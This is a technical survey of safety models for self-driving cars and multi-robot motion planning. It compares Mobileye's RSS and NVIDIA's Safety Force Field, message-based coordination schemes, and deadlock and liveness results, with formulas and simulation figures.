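When a car cuts in closely, both drivers have duties. Suppose a car at 20 m/s moves into the path of one at 30 m/s, and both have the same braking limits. The faster car may need 112.5 m to stop, and the slower one may stop in 25 m, so the gap has to be at least 87.5 m. If it is only 60 m, the claimed sets will overlap as the slower car moves across. In the analysis by Nistér and colleagues, the car cutting in has to steer back, but it need not brake, since accelerating would help more. The car behind has to brake, and it may swerve away from the other car but must not steer towards it.

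If there is a third car on the far side, the car behind cannot swerve away and can only brake hard in its lane. When two cars' paths cross, both usually have to brake hard unless one has given way in time.

According to Ng, in *DRIVE Labs*, the model in NVIDIA's cars checks each command from the main planner or the human driver. It replaces any unsafe command with the safe combination of braking and steering that changes the original least. For example, it might steer the car onto the hard shoulder if braking alone would come too late.

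### The safe following distance in RSS

Mobileye's model starts from the legal idea of a duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this into five rules:

1. Keep far enough back that you never run into the car in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move into their lane.
3. Do not insist on your priority if someone fails to yield.
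4. Take extra care where something blocks your view.
5. Prevent an accident whenever you can do so without causing a second one.

To make the first rule exact, they calculate how far a car must stay behind another to be able to stop in the worst case they consider reasonable. The leader, driving at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking the model allows. The follower, driving at v_r, takes a time ρ to respond. During that time it may even be accelerating, at up to a rate α, so it covers

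v_r ρ + ½ α ρ²

and reaches a speed of v_r + αρ. It then brakes at b, the weakest braking the model allows, and needs a further

(v_r + αρ)² / (2b)

to stop. Meanwhile, the leader travels v_f²/(2B). The smallest safe gap is the follower's total distance minus the leader's:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ α ρ² + (v_r + αρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose that both cars drive at 20 m/s, the response time is one second, α is 2 m/s², and the braking limits are again 4 and 8 m/s². The follower travels 21 m before it responds and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 60.5 m to stop, and the leader needs 25 m. The safe gap is

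21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m,

or about 2.8 seconds of driving. A computer that responds in 0.2 seconds needs only about 31 m.

The required gap depends heavily on how hard the leader could brake. If it could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a high limit on the leader's braking makes the model more realistic but the driving more timid. They want regulators to set the limits, since every driver relies on the others to keep to them.

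For the first ρ seconds after the gap becomes too small, the follower may do anything except accelerate faster than α. It then has to brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped. The leader only has to avoid braking harder than B, as in NVIDIA's model.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a follower who responds in this way never hits the leader. The gap is safe when the drive begins. If it later becomes unsafe, at that moment it is still, by definition, just large enough for the response to prevent a collision until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. A stopped follower waits for a safe gap, and then the same argument applies again.

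Under the rules, each of the other cars sets an upper limit on the driver's acceleration, and the driver obeys the lowest. These limits do not conflict, so a computer can check the neighbours one at a time. Conflicts could arise if the rules also required the leader to speed up when someone approached too fast from behind, because it might have to brake for a car in front of it at the same time.

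When two cars drive towards each other, both have to brake. RSS requires the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. If it brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s², with the same speeds and response time as before, the safe gap is about 183 m.

### Sideways distance and blame

Cars can also collide by drifting sideways into each other. The safe lateral distance is large enough that both cars can accelerate towards each other during the response time, then brake sideways until they stop drifting, and still be a small distance μ apart. Cars always wobble slightly within their lanes, so RSS treats a small enough wobble as no sideways movement.

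For example, suppose one car drifts at 0.5 m/s towards another that is holding its lane. The response time is one second, sideways acceleration can reach 0.2 m/s², sideways braking is at least 0.8 m/s², and μ is 10 cm. In the worst case, the first car moves 0.91 m closer and the second 0.13 m. Adding μ gives a safe lateral distance of about 1.1 m.

A situation is dangerous only if both the distance along the road and the distance across it are unsafe. Two cars driving side by side are too close along the road, but this is harmless while they stay in their lanes. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the cars were side by side and one drifted towards the other, both have to stop moving sideways towards each other. If one was behind the other and came too close, it has to brake.

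Under RSS, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible for a collision, and that is not always the driver of the rear car. For example, if two cars are driving up a hill and the one in front rolls back into the other, the driver in front is responsible.

Under the fifth rule, if another driver fails to respond properly, the car must brake or swerve to avoid the collision whenever it can, even though it is not at fault. The manoeuvre must prevent the collision if the other driver carries on as before, and end in a state that is no longer dangerous. Its start must also be a proper response to every other car nearby, so that avoiding one accident doesn't cause another.

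### Collisions despite a proper response

A driver can behave properly under RSS and still collide, for example because another driver exceeds the limits. Suppose the leader in the earlier example crashes into a stationary lorry and stops dead. The follower is 56.5 m behind and takes a second to respond. If it then brakes at only 4 m/s², the minimum for a proper response, it hits the leader at 14 m/s. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it can stop with about 5 m to spare. The basic duty allows the weaker braking, but the duty to avoid accidents requires the harder braking if the car recognises the need in time.

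A collision can also happen when everyone keeps within the limits, if the limits are badly chosen. The distance formula compares only where the two cars stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this is enough if the follower's minimum braking b is weaker than the leader's maximum braking B. But they suggest a higher b for self-driving cars, which may brake better than human drivers. If regulators also set a low B for heavy lorries, b could be larger than B.

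Suppose a car at 30 m/s, whose minimum braking is 8 m/s², approaches a lorry at 20 m/s, whose maximum braking is 4 m/s². If the car responds instantly, it needs 56.25 m to stop and the lorry needs 50 m, so the formula gives a safe gap of 6.25 m. But if both start braking at that distance, the car hits the lorry after 0.7 seconds, while it is still 7 m/s faster. To avoid the collision, the car must slow to the lorry's speed before reaching it, which requires a gap of 12.5 m. NVIDIA's model would detect the problem because it compares the claimed sets at every moment.

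The proof in the 2017 paper was written by hand, and this condition appears only in the middle of it. Formal verification, of the kind Loos and colleagues carried out for aircraft, makes such a condition explicit, because a step that depends on an unstated assumption fails the computer's check. But a computer-checked proof would not show that real drivers and brakes stay within the limits.

RSS also lets a driver assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If that car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle it was hiding, the driver behind may be unable to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that it may be unclear who is responsible, because the driver who broke the rules was not in the collision and the driver behind made an assumption that the rules allow. Their proof that no collisions occur still holds if everyone follows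 the rules, since the driver in front would then have braked earlier.

Suk, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator*, tested both models in simulated traffic where other cars sometimes ignored their surroundings and the traffic lights. They used Intel's open-source software for RSS, which implements only part of the model. NVIDIA's code is not public, so they wrote their own version of the Safety Force Field. For each level of aggression, they averaged the results of 50 runs:

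| Aggression of other cars | Arrivals, RSS | Arrivals, Safety Force Field | Time steps without an accident, RSS | Time steps without an accident, Safety Force Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.40 | 2,115 | 2,495 |
| Low | 0.40 | 1.36 | 2,427 | 2,287 |
| Intermediate | 0.26 | 1.24 | 2,173 | 2,050 |
| High | 0.44 | 1.00 | 2,594 | 1,886 |

The RSS car went longer without an accident at three of the four levels, but reached its destination far less often. The results do not settle which model is better, because RSS acted as a check on another driving program, while the Safety Force Field version did the driving itself. The Safety Force Field version also used a neural network to predict the claimed sets from how cars usually move. Its predictions may leave out places a car could still reach within its braking limits, so NVIDIA's proof does not cover this version.

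### Direction, reaction time and right of way

The clearest technical difference between the models is how they treat distances along and across the road. On a road with lanes, RSS measures the two separately and requires at least one to be safe. NVIDIA's Safety Force Field compares the cars' actual shapes in space and time. This matters when a car moves diagonally into a slow, crowded lane. Its front is already in the new lane while its tail is still beside the car it wants to get in front of. The two cars overlap when measured along the road and when measured across it, even though there is space between their bodies.

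Nistér and colleagues argue that a model with separate distances would forbid this manoeuvre, which drivers need in congested traffic. Claimed sets allow it if everyone is moving slowly enough to stop in time. The objection does not apply to all of RSS, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also compare paths in two dimensions for places without lanes, such as car parks. Ng acknowledges that comparing full shapes takes more computing power, which NVIDIA provides with its own graphics processors.

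RSS includes reaction time in the safe distance. The Safety Force Field defines only when a car must start to brake and leaves each manufacturer to make sure its cars do so in time, so a slower computer has to send the command earlier. Nistér and colleagues prefer this because others on the road can observe when a car brakes, but not how long its computer took to decide.

The difference is smaller in practice. In the example with two cars at 20 m/s, the Safety Force Field requires a gap of 25 m. To meet that requirement, a follower that takes one second to respond and may accelerate in the meantime has to start reacting at 56.5 m, the same distance as under RSS. The patent application describes a similar calculation of every state that another road user could reach during the delay. A car usually doesn't need to calculate such a range for itself, because it has a record of the commands it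 has already sent.

Both models adopt the principle that right of way is given, not taken, so a driver with a green light still has to brake for a car stuck in the junction. But RSS builds priority into its definition of a safe distance. If a car on a side road fails to stop at a junction, RSS requires its driver to brake but lets a car on the main road drive normally at first. The main-road driver has to avoid the collision only once it becomes clear that the other driver is not responding properly. Under the Safety Force Field, both drivers have to act as soon as their claimed sets are about to overlap.

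NVIDIA handles priority in a separate layer of software because Nistér and colleagues do not want basic collision avoidance to depend on whether the car has correctly interpreted a traffic light or a sign that bans U-turns on certain afternoons. As a result, a car can obey the Safety Force Field while stopped in the middle of a junction, blocking everyone else. RSS requires information about who has priority, but this lets traffic on the main road flow without slowing for every car waiting at a side road.

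### The dispute between the companies

When NVIDIA announced the Safety Force Field in March 2019, Mobileye accused it of copying. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) calls NVIDIA's model a close replica of RSS with new names. For example, it equates the "proper response" in RSS with NVIDIA's "safety procedure". Mobileye also says that NVIDIA approached it about working together in 2018 and then backed out.

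Some of the resemblance is hard to miss, including the same phrase about right of way. However, the models do not work in the same way. RSS has separate definitions for followers, oncoming cars, sideways movement and junctions, while NVIDIA derives all the duties from one rule about the safety potential. NVIDIA also dates its own full mathematical account to 2017, the year in which Mobileye published RSS.

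Mobileye's more important objection is that NVIDIA never specified the safety procedure, apart from one example that Mobileye considers too simple to be useful. Without that specification, outsiders cannot calculate a claimed set or check the guarantee. NVIDIA's patent application, published that August, supplies part of what is missing, with equations for braking in a straight line. It describes the procedures with steering only in words and does not set the braking limits. RSS is far more explicit about what each driver has to do, but it also leaves regulators to choose the values of its limits.

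NVIDIA bases its case on the crowded lane change and on the danger of allowing exceptions to braking. If a car need not brake when it has priority, a mistake about priority can cause a crash. This concern is reasonable, although the duty to avoid accidents in RSS reduces the risk.

### Products and standards

Mobileye reported in 2019 that Baidu and Valeo had publicly adopted RSS, and that a Chinese standards body had approved a working group to standardise it. Researchers can easily test RSS with Intel's open-source library, which works with CARLA, the simulator that Suk and colleagues used.

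NVIDIA gave approved developers access to the Safety Force Field through DriveWorks, its software kit for self-driving cars. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Actuation Workflow* describes a module that replaces unsafe commands with safe ones, in a release marked for test and development only. The module only brakes unless developers switch on steering. In the sample program in the *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the claimed sets allow for reaction time only if the developer asks for it.

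In March 2025, NVIDIA brought its car safety technology together under the name Halos. NVIDIA describes Halos as a combination of classical software and AI models that drive the car from end to end, and its overview does not mention the Safety Force Field by name. The company may still use the method, but it no longer presents it as the centre of its safety system.

Part of the debate has moved into standards. In its safety report for autonomous vehicles, NVIDIA lists its contribution to IEEE 2846-2022, a standard on the assumptions behind models of safe driving. Both the Safety Force Field and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety need such assumptions, because neither can be used to calculate a safe following distance without assuming how hard the car in front might brake.

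## What messages and turn-taking add

A robot without messages has to allow for a neighbour braking at any moment, even when the neighbour intends to drive on. Messages can remove this restriction by letting robots announce their plans. Without an agreed order of moves, a robot also chooses its next move at the same time as its neighbour, so the two have to share the slack between them. Taking turns can remove that restriction. Several methods use messages, turn-taking or both and still require every agent to keep a fallback, so comparing them with methods that use neither can show what agents lose without coordination.

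### Broadcasting a plan with its fallback

The robots designed by Bekris and colleagues plan in cycles. While a robot carries out its current plan, it works out one for the next cycle and attaches a fallback that begins where the plan ends. The robots have no common clock, and their cycles can differ in length. Every plan has to satisfy a safety invariant with three parts:

- The plan avoids all fixed obstacles.
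- It stays clear of whatever the other robots do during the same cycle.
- The plan followed by its fallback stays clear of every other robot's plan followed by its fallback.

To maintain this invariant, each robot repeats the same procedure in every cycle:

1. It generates candidate plans and attaches a fallback to each. It discards any that would hit an obstacle or conflict with the latest plan and fallback it has received from a neighbour.
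2. Shortly before the cycle ends, it checks the remaining candidates against messages that have arrived in the meantime.
3. It picks the candidate that brings it closest to its goal and broadcasts it, with the fallback attached.
4. If every neighbour acknowledges the message in time, the robot follows the new plan. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback of its old plan and tells the neighbours so.

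The robot also uses its old fallback if no candidate is left or if a new message arrives during the final check.

Suppose A broadcasts a new plan and B acknowledges it, but the acknowledgement gets lost. A then brakes, although B expects it to drive on. They still don't collide, because B has to stay clear of both A's new plan and A's old fallback.

Bekris and colleagues simulated up to 32 robots in a square 1 km across, with ten runs for each setting. No robots collided in any layout. When they removed the fallbacks, every run with 4, 8 or 16 robots at an intersection of two corridors failed. This comparison shows the value of fallbacks more than the value of messages. Two plans can be compatible throughout the next cycle and still leave the robots in an inevitable collision state at the end of it.

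The messages also let robots vote on each other's plans. Before a robot decides, it sends the end points of its 15 best plans to at most five neighbours, which lower the scores of those close to where they are heading. This voting shortened the most crowded runs. If a vote is lost, the robot decides without it. Even with 32 robots and voting switched on, each robot needed less than 1.1 kilobytes per second on average.

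### Radio range, speed and planning distance

Robots that rely on messages have to make contact while they still have room to stop. Bekris and colleagues give each robot half the radio range for this, minus half a robot's diameter. Its top speed v then has to satisfy

v(δ + δ_max) + v²/(2a) = (E − S)/2,

where δ is the length of its current cycle, δ_max the longest cycle that any robot may use, a the braking limit, E the radio range and S the diameter of a robot. The first term covers one cycle that the robot may complete before it makes contact and another in which it exchanges plans. The second term is its stopping distance.

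In the simulations, the radio range was 300 m, the braking limit 7.5 m/s² and the longest cycle 5 seconds. For robots 60 m across, about the size of the simulated ones, the formula allows 11 m/s with a 5-second cycle and 15 m/s with a 2-second cycle. At 11 m/s, a robot needs about 8 m of its 120 m to stop. It travels the rest while it plans and waits for answers. With a range of 100 m, the speed limit falls to 2 m/s, and simulated robots with this range were too slow to reach their goals.

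Aircraft needed even more room because they took up to 70 seconds to enter their holding circles. Bekris and colleagues had to extend the radio range to 1 km, the full width of the map. Groups of two, four and eight aircraft then flew without collisions, but many runs ended before every aircraft had arrived.

R3R, the method of Vielmetti and colleagues, limits how far ahead an agent may plan. Each agent always follows a committed trajectory made up of part of its intended plan and then a fallback, which leads to a set of safe end states called a backup set. When an agent replans, it checks the latest possible time for switching to the fallback, then earlier and earlier times until it finds one that is safe. If none is safe, it continues on its old trajectory.

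The whole committed trajectory has to stay within a radius R of the place where the agent adopted it. The radio range has to be

3R + δ,

where δ now stands for the smallest distance allowed between two agents. Suppose A adopts a trajectory first and B adopts one later. They can come too close only if their two starting places are less than 2R + δ apart. But A may have travelled up to R from its starting place by the time B plans, so B has to hear from every agent within 3R + δ of its own position.

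The message-free method with limited sensing needs a sensing range of only two disc radii, because observers recalculate each disc from the agent's current position. In R3R, the radius must also allow for the intended plan.

Vielmetti and colleagues tested R3R on simulated vehicles that move at constant speed and cannot turn sharply, like fixed-wing aircraft. In a city-like environment about 100 units across, the radio range was 16 units, the minimum separation 0.5 and the planning radius 5.16. They ran each scenario five times, with up to 128 agents, and no two agents ever came closer than the minimum separation. With 128 agents, 97% reached their goals, and the others blocked each other. In every smaller scenario, all agents reached their goals. Each agent has to consider only the others within radio range, so the computation stays small. With 32 agents in the city, each had 4.7 neighbours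 on average, and replanning took 1.4 milliseconds.

For comparison, they tested an ordinary predictive controller that tries to avoid neighbours within radio range but keeps no fallback. With 16 agents in an empty area, its safety rate was 75% with a radio range of 10 units and 37.5% with a range of 1 or 2. Agents sometimes came into range too late to avoid a collision. The city tests used different settings, so their rates are not directly comparable with these.

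### Updating one at a time

R3R also requires that two agents within radio range never update their committed trajectories at the same moment. Otherwise both might use the same slack, as in the earlier example of two robots that approach each other head-on from 5.8 m apart. If A updates first, it can use 0.6 m of the 0.8 m of slack and keep its speed. B then receives A's new trajectory, calculates that 0.2 m is left, and slows to 2.6 m/s.

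*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) suggests enforcing this condition by giving each agent its own time slot. With slots of 10 milliseconds, for example, 50 agents would each get a turn every half second. Between turns, an agent continues on a trajectory already known to be safe. The paper applies the idea to drones flying in formation behind a leader, whose route is safe and known in advance. A follower's fallback is to join the leader's route at a safe distance from the others. In 100 simulated flights through a city, no drones collided.

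The robots of Bekris and colleagues don't have slots, so two of them can broadcast incompatible plans at the same time. When that happens, neither acknowledges the other's message and both carry out their fallbacks. This is safe but inefficient, because the simulated cycles lasted at least two seconds, long enough for the two robots in the example to stop completely.

Schildbach's equal split, which uses no messages, would slow each robot only to 2.8 m/s. If the robots update in turn, A stays at 3 m/s and B slows to 2.6 m/s, so they approach each other at the same speed as with the split. Taking turns lets one robot continue undisturbed while the other makes all the adjustments, but it doesn't create any extra space between them.

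### An order assigned in advance

Only one robot can go first at a crossing, so it helps if that robot can continue undisturbed. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (Gregoire, 2014) assumes a predetermined crossing order for every pair of robots whose paths cross. The robots follow fixed paths and cannot reverse. They don't need to know each other's intended speeds.

Gregoire calls a state brake-safe if all the robots could brake as hard as possible from it without colliding or violating the order. The requirement to keep the order makes this stricter than the separation rule. In the earlier crossing example, two robots each 3.2 m from the crossing can both stop 1.7 m before it, so their fallbacks do not conflict. But if A has priority, the state is not brake-safe, because A can get past only if B is at least 2 m from the crossing, and B would stop 30 cm too close.

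At every step, a robot checks what would happen if it accelerated as hard as possible for one step while the robots with priority over it braked as hard as possible, and then they all braked. It accelerates if this would neither cause a collision nor violate the order, and otherwise brakes as hard as it can. In the example, A never has to take B into account. B needs 1.5 m to stop and has to stay 2 m from the crossing, so it must start braking no later than 3.5 m from the crossing. If B is 4.3 m away at its top speed of 3 m/s, another step of 0.2 seconds takes it to 3.7 m, so it may drive on. The next step would take it to 3.1 m, so it brakes.

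The proof uses induction, starting from a brake-safe state. There are two cases for a robot B that has to give way to A:

- If B brakes, it is exactly where it would be if everyone had braked. A is at least as far along its path as it would be in that case. This can only help, because A will clear the crossing sooner.
- If B accelerates, it has already checked that this is safe even if A brakes. Anything else A can do takes it further along its path, which again can only help.

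The new state is therefore also brake-safe. The same argument works if a robot drives more slowly than the rule allows. Any robot may brake at any time and for any length of time, for example because a pedestrian steps into the road or the robot has lost its sensors or radio link. Gregoire contrasts this with systems in which a central computer reserves space for each vehicle at particular times. Those systems are safe only if every vehicle keeps to its timetable.

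Grégoire, Bonnabel and de La Fortelle (2013), in *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints*, simulated an earlier version at an intersection of four paths, giving priority to whichever robot reached a shared area first. At 10% of the maximum traffic density, no robots collided, and they took less than 15% longer than they would have alone. This simple priority policy can lead to deadlock, so the researchers did not test it in dense traffic.

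### Precedence by position, and tokens for conflicts

Agents can also work out most of the order of precedence for themselves. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) simulates cars on a grid of lanes and intersections with traffic lights. A car has precedence over every car behind it on the same road going the same direction, even one in the next lane. Two cars side by side have equal precedence. Cars on different roads have no order between them, and the traffic lights keep them apart. The order cannot contain a cycle, since no car can be ahead of itself.

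Each car reserves a backup action, which is to brake in a straight line as hard as it can until it stops. It may do this at any time, and is not at fault if a collision happens while it is braking. It chooses its intended action by ranking the possibilities by ten rules, with safety at the top. The ranking method comes from *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019).

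The order does not settle every conflict over a lane change. A car that wants to change lanes sends a request to any car beside or behind it whose intended action conflicts with its own. The cars then compare token counts. The highest count wins, and identification numbers break ties. A car's count rises by one at every step in which it makes no progress and returns to zero when it makes progress. A car that receives a request and loses has to take its backup action. A car may not change lanes at all if doing so would leave another car without a safe backup action, even if that other car braked as hard as it could.

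The safety proof again uses induction. It assumes that every car has a safe backup action at the start of a step and goes through the possible relations between two cars:

- **Cars ahead:** a car chooses only actions that leave it enough room to stop behind them.
- **Cars behind:** they have kept enough distance for the car in front to brake fully, and it may not move into their lane if that would leave them too little room.
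- **Cars alongside:** they start in different lanes, so they can collide only if one of them changes lanes. At most one car wins each conflict.
- **Cars on other roads:** the traffic lights and the rules for turning left keep them apart.

Every car therefore still has a safe backup action at the next step.

In 100 runs on each of three maps, no cars collided. On average, 77% of the cars reached their destinations within 250 steps on a straight road, compared with 36% and 43% on two grids of city blocks. New cars entered throughout each run, so some had little time to arrive. The runs also had more cars than the paper's proof of progress allows.

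### When messages fail

The four methods differ most in what happens when a message does not arrive. Schildbach's Contingency Model-based Control serves as the message-free comparison:

| Method | What an agent must know about the others | What the proof guarantees | If messages fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency Model-based Control | Current positions and velocities, and the shared braking rule | No collisions, and an acceptable plan at every step | Not applicable |
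| Bekris and colleagues | Plans and fallbacks of all neighbours | No collisions, without a common clock | The robot carries out its old fallback |
| R3R, by Vielmetti and colleagues | Committed trajectories and backup sets of all agents in radio range | No collisions, even as agents join | Not covered |
| Cai and colleagues | Positions, velocities, intended actions and token counts nearby | No collisions, and arrival in sparse traffic | Not covered |
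| Gregoire | Paths, current states and the assigned order | No collisions, and all robots get across if the order has no cycles | The robot brakes |

Only the method of Bekris and colleagues has a built-in way to handle lost plans, and it still requires two robots to exchange messages successfully when they first come into range. A robot must take precautions if it senses a neighbour that it should be able to hear but cannot. Gregoire's robots are safe without a link once they know the order, as long as they brake when they cannot tell where the others are.

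R3R assumes that messages arrive instantly. If B misses A's latest update, it plans around a trajectory that A has already abandoned. Cai and colleagues assume no communication errors. If a request gets lost, one car may win the right to change lanes while the car beside it gets no signal to brake. In both methods, the agents could wait for acknowledgements, but they would need extra room to cover the delay.

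Delays can also increase the number of messages. *Safe Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Minimal Communication* (2025) tested a controller designed to send as few messages as possible. With two vehicles that had different sensors, the controller had to send more as the delay grew.

### Knowing intentions and deciding who goes first

Robots that know each other's intentions can enter some states that the message-free rule forbids. In one such state, A is 1 m before the crossing and B is 3.2 m before it. They avoid a collision if A drives on and B brakes, but not if both brake. Schildbach's rule and Gregoire's would both keep the robots out of this state. Under R3R, A could already have committed to driving through and stopping on the far side, and B to stopping short of the crossing. A's fallback still ends safely, but it doesn't have to begin at once.

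This gain also depends on timing. The robots of Bekris and colleagues, which have no common clock, would reject the same pair of plans because B's stopping point is only 1.7 m from A's path.

Messages also give agents a wider choice of fallbacks. Aircraft that follow the roundabout policy always circle to the right, so that others can work out where they will be. Under R3R, an aircraft chooses where to circle as part of its planning and sends the location to its neighbours. A warehouse robot could likewise announce which gap between shelves it would swerve into, and others could keep that gap clear.

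Deciding who goes first, by contrast, spares one agent from slowing down for the other and can keep the waiting agent from stopping in the way. None of the experiments above tested the same planner with and without each kind of information, so they do not show which kind matters more for travel times.

Agents can sometimes establish an order without messages. Drivers can see who is ahead, and two robots at a crossing could follow a rule that the one on the right goes first. This rule would still be coordination-free, but it can fail to decide who goes first. If four robots reach a crossroads together, each has another on its right, so the rule gives none of them priority. The tokens of Cai and colleagues avoid such ties and give priority to whoever has waited longest, but a car that has just arrived cannot see how long the others have been waiting, so it needs messages to find out.

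## Deadlock and the cost of stopping

If four robots meet at a crossroads and each waits for the one on its right, they are safe. They satisfy the separation rule and would still satisfy it if none of them ever moved again. Cai and colleagues concede that their own safety proof would also hold if every car stopped forever.

Engineers treat safety and liveness as separate properties. Safety means that no two agents ever collide, and liveness means that every agent eventually reaches its goal. A group can lose liveness through deadlock, in which the agents stand still and each waits for another to move. It can also lose it through livelock, in which the agents keep moving without getting closer to their goals, like two people in a hallway who keep stepping to the same side.

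### Two robots in a corridor

Two robots are enough to cause a deadlock. Suppose two robots using Schildbach's method, each with a radius of 1 m, meet in a corridor 3 m wide. A is heading for a goal to the east, and B for one to the west. They brake and stop with their centres 2 m apart, the smallest distance the method allows.

Both robots now obey every constraint by standing still. Their speed is zero, so their predicted positions under the shared braking rule are their current ones. The plane between them lies 1 m from each centre, and each robot has a radius of 1 m, so neither has room to move forward. Nothing changes at the next step, so they can stand there forever.

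The intended plans don't resolve the deadlock, because only a plan's first action has to fit the fallback. A can plan to wait for 0.2 seconds and then drive straight through B, and one step later it makes the same plan again. The robots can't pass each other, because that would take a corridor 4 m wide. One of them has to reverse out, but its objective function penalises moving further from its target.

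Two robots can also block each other in an open hall. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) prove this in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* for controllers based on control barrier functions. A control barrier function measures how far the robots are from a collision, for example as the squared distance between them minus the square of the smallest distance allowed. The controller picks the velocity closest to the desired one among those that keep this measure from falling too fast.

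If two robots and their goals all lie on one line, and each robot has to get past the other, they always end in deadlock, even if one heads for its goal more aggressively. The pull of the goal and the push away from the other robot act along the same line and cancel out, with no sideways component to steer either robot around the other. When Grover and colleagues ran such a controller on three small wheeled robots, they got stuck and someone had to free them by hand.

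### How often agents get stuck

Schildbach does not report how many deadlocks occurred in his two simulations. Jankovic and Santillo counted deadlocks for several barrier-function controllers in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* (2020). They put five discs of radius 2 into a circle of radius 11, gave each a random start and destination, and ran every controller from the same 100 starting positions. All the runs that had not finished after 100 seconds were gridlocked.

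The three simplest message-free controllers let some agents overlap, so Jankovic and Santillo repeated the runs with a larger required distance between agents, based on each controller's worst violation.

| How each agent avoids the others | Gridlocked runs | Gridlocked runs with added margin | Average time in seconds | Average time with added margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A central controller knows what everyone wants | 0 | 0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
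| Takes full responsibility itself | 3 | 11 | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Takes half the responsibility | 4 | 5 | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Calculates everyone's actions, assuming the others want to keep their velocity | 4 | 5 | 14.6 | 15.4 |
| Calculates everyone's actions and corrects for what the others actually do | 0 | 0 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

The averages exclude gridlocked runs. The margin increased gridlocks most, from 3 to 11, under the most defensive controller, in which each agent takes full responsibility for avoiding collisions.

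The last controller exchanged no messages and did as well as the central one. It compares the acceleration it calculated for each neighbour with the one it observes, and uses the difference at the next step. It must therefore measure or estimate its neighbours' accelerations, and the existing proof that it prevents collisions covers only two agents. A hundred runs without gridlock are compatible with a true gridlock rate of up to about 3%.

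Berkane and Dimarogonas, in *Reciprocal Safety Velocity Cones for Decentralized Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated more crowded spaces. Their agents never choose a velocity that would bring them closer to a nearby agent's current position. The paper proves that no agents collide and that each one either reaches its goal or deadlocks with others.

Deadlocks were rarer when the agents filled less of the space. Berkane and Dimarogonas did 1,000 random runs with 36 agents, which covered 28% of the area, and 1,000 with 20 agents, which covered 16%. The curves they fitted to the results imply that on average about 16% of the agents got stuck in the runs with 36 and 14% in the runs with 20, though they call the number of deadlocks marginal. In one run they show, 15 of the 36 agents never arrived.

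### A proof of progress in sparse traffic

Cai and colleagues prove liveness for their simulated cars, but only if there are few of them. Their roads form city blocks, and if a line of cars fills the loop around a block, each car waits for the one in front and none can move.

To exclude this, they count the grid squares in the smallest loop, leaving out the intersections. If there are M squares, the number of cars N has to satisfy

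N < M − 1.

If the smallest loop has 40 squares, the proof allows at most 38 cars on the whole road network, however large it is, so every loop always has at least two empty squares.

The rest of the proof works backwards from the exits. The car closest to an exit can eventually leave, which makes room for the car behind it, and so on back through the network. The token counts ensure that a car waiting to change lanes eventually gets priority.

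The limit is very cautious because it allows for the worst possible choice of routes, with every car in the same small loop. The simulations exceeded it, and no deadlock occurred in any of the 300 runs. Real traffic would exceed it too, in which case the proof guarantees safety but not freedom from deadlock.

### Coming to rest, but not necessarily at the goal

Studt and Schildbach call their convergence result "Lyapunov-type", after a standard method for proving that a system settles down. The method tracks a quantity that can only fall, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Here the quantity is the cost J of an agent's fallback, which satisfies

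J(t + 1) ≤ J(t) − ℓ(t).

The amount ℓ(t) is never negative. It measures how far the agent's current state and control input are from those at the end of its fallback.

Since J cannot fall below zero, the sum of all the amounts ℓ(t) cannot exceed the initial cost. In the May 2026 simulations, ℓ is at least 0.1 whenever an agent is more than 1 m from the point where its fallback ends. An agent whose fallback starts with a cost of 100 can therefore spend at most 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, more than 1 m from that point. In the long run ℓ approaches zero, which means that the speed of robots whose safe end state is standing still also approaches zero.

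The result therefore promises that each robot will settle down, but not that it will do so at its destination. Studt and Schildbach distinguish three outcomes:

- From some point on, the fallback can always end at the destination. The agent then converges to its destination.
- Something blocks the way permanently, and the best end state the agent can reach stays the same. The agent converges to that state.
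- The end state keeps changing. The agent follows it ever more closely, but the proof does not say that it settles in one place.

The robots in the corridor are an example of the second outcome. Suppose A has stopped 10 m short of its destination. In the simulations, the cost of a stationary robot's fallback is the square of its distance from its destination, so A's cost stays at 100 forever, which the constraint allows.

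The constraint even prevents A from giving way. If A reversed 5 m into a side bay, its fallback would end 15 m from the destination and have a cost of at least 225. The rule against rising costs forbids this as long as A's destination stays the same. Berkane and Dimarogonas's agents have the same limitation, because their distance from the goal can never increase.

### Remedies and the safety proof

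Safety in the three message-free planners depends only on the fallback, so the safety proof still holds if a remedy for deadlock changes only what an agent tries to do. A remedy that overrides the constraints on the fallback needs a new proof.

**Passing on the right.** Two robots that meet head-on in a wide corridor can each move to their right. The plane between them stops them moving forward but lets them slide along it. After each has moved 1 m, their centres are 2.8 m apart and offset sideways by 2 m, so they can drive past each other. The proof still holds because the robots check their fallbacks at every step.

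Rules that fix the passing side require robots to agree on it beforehand or exchange messages, so Jankovic and Santillo left such rules out of their comparison. According to the review of earlier methods in *LiveNet* (2024), these fixed rules push robots further off course than necessary and often fail among unpredictable agents that may not cooperate.

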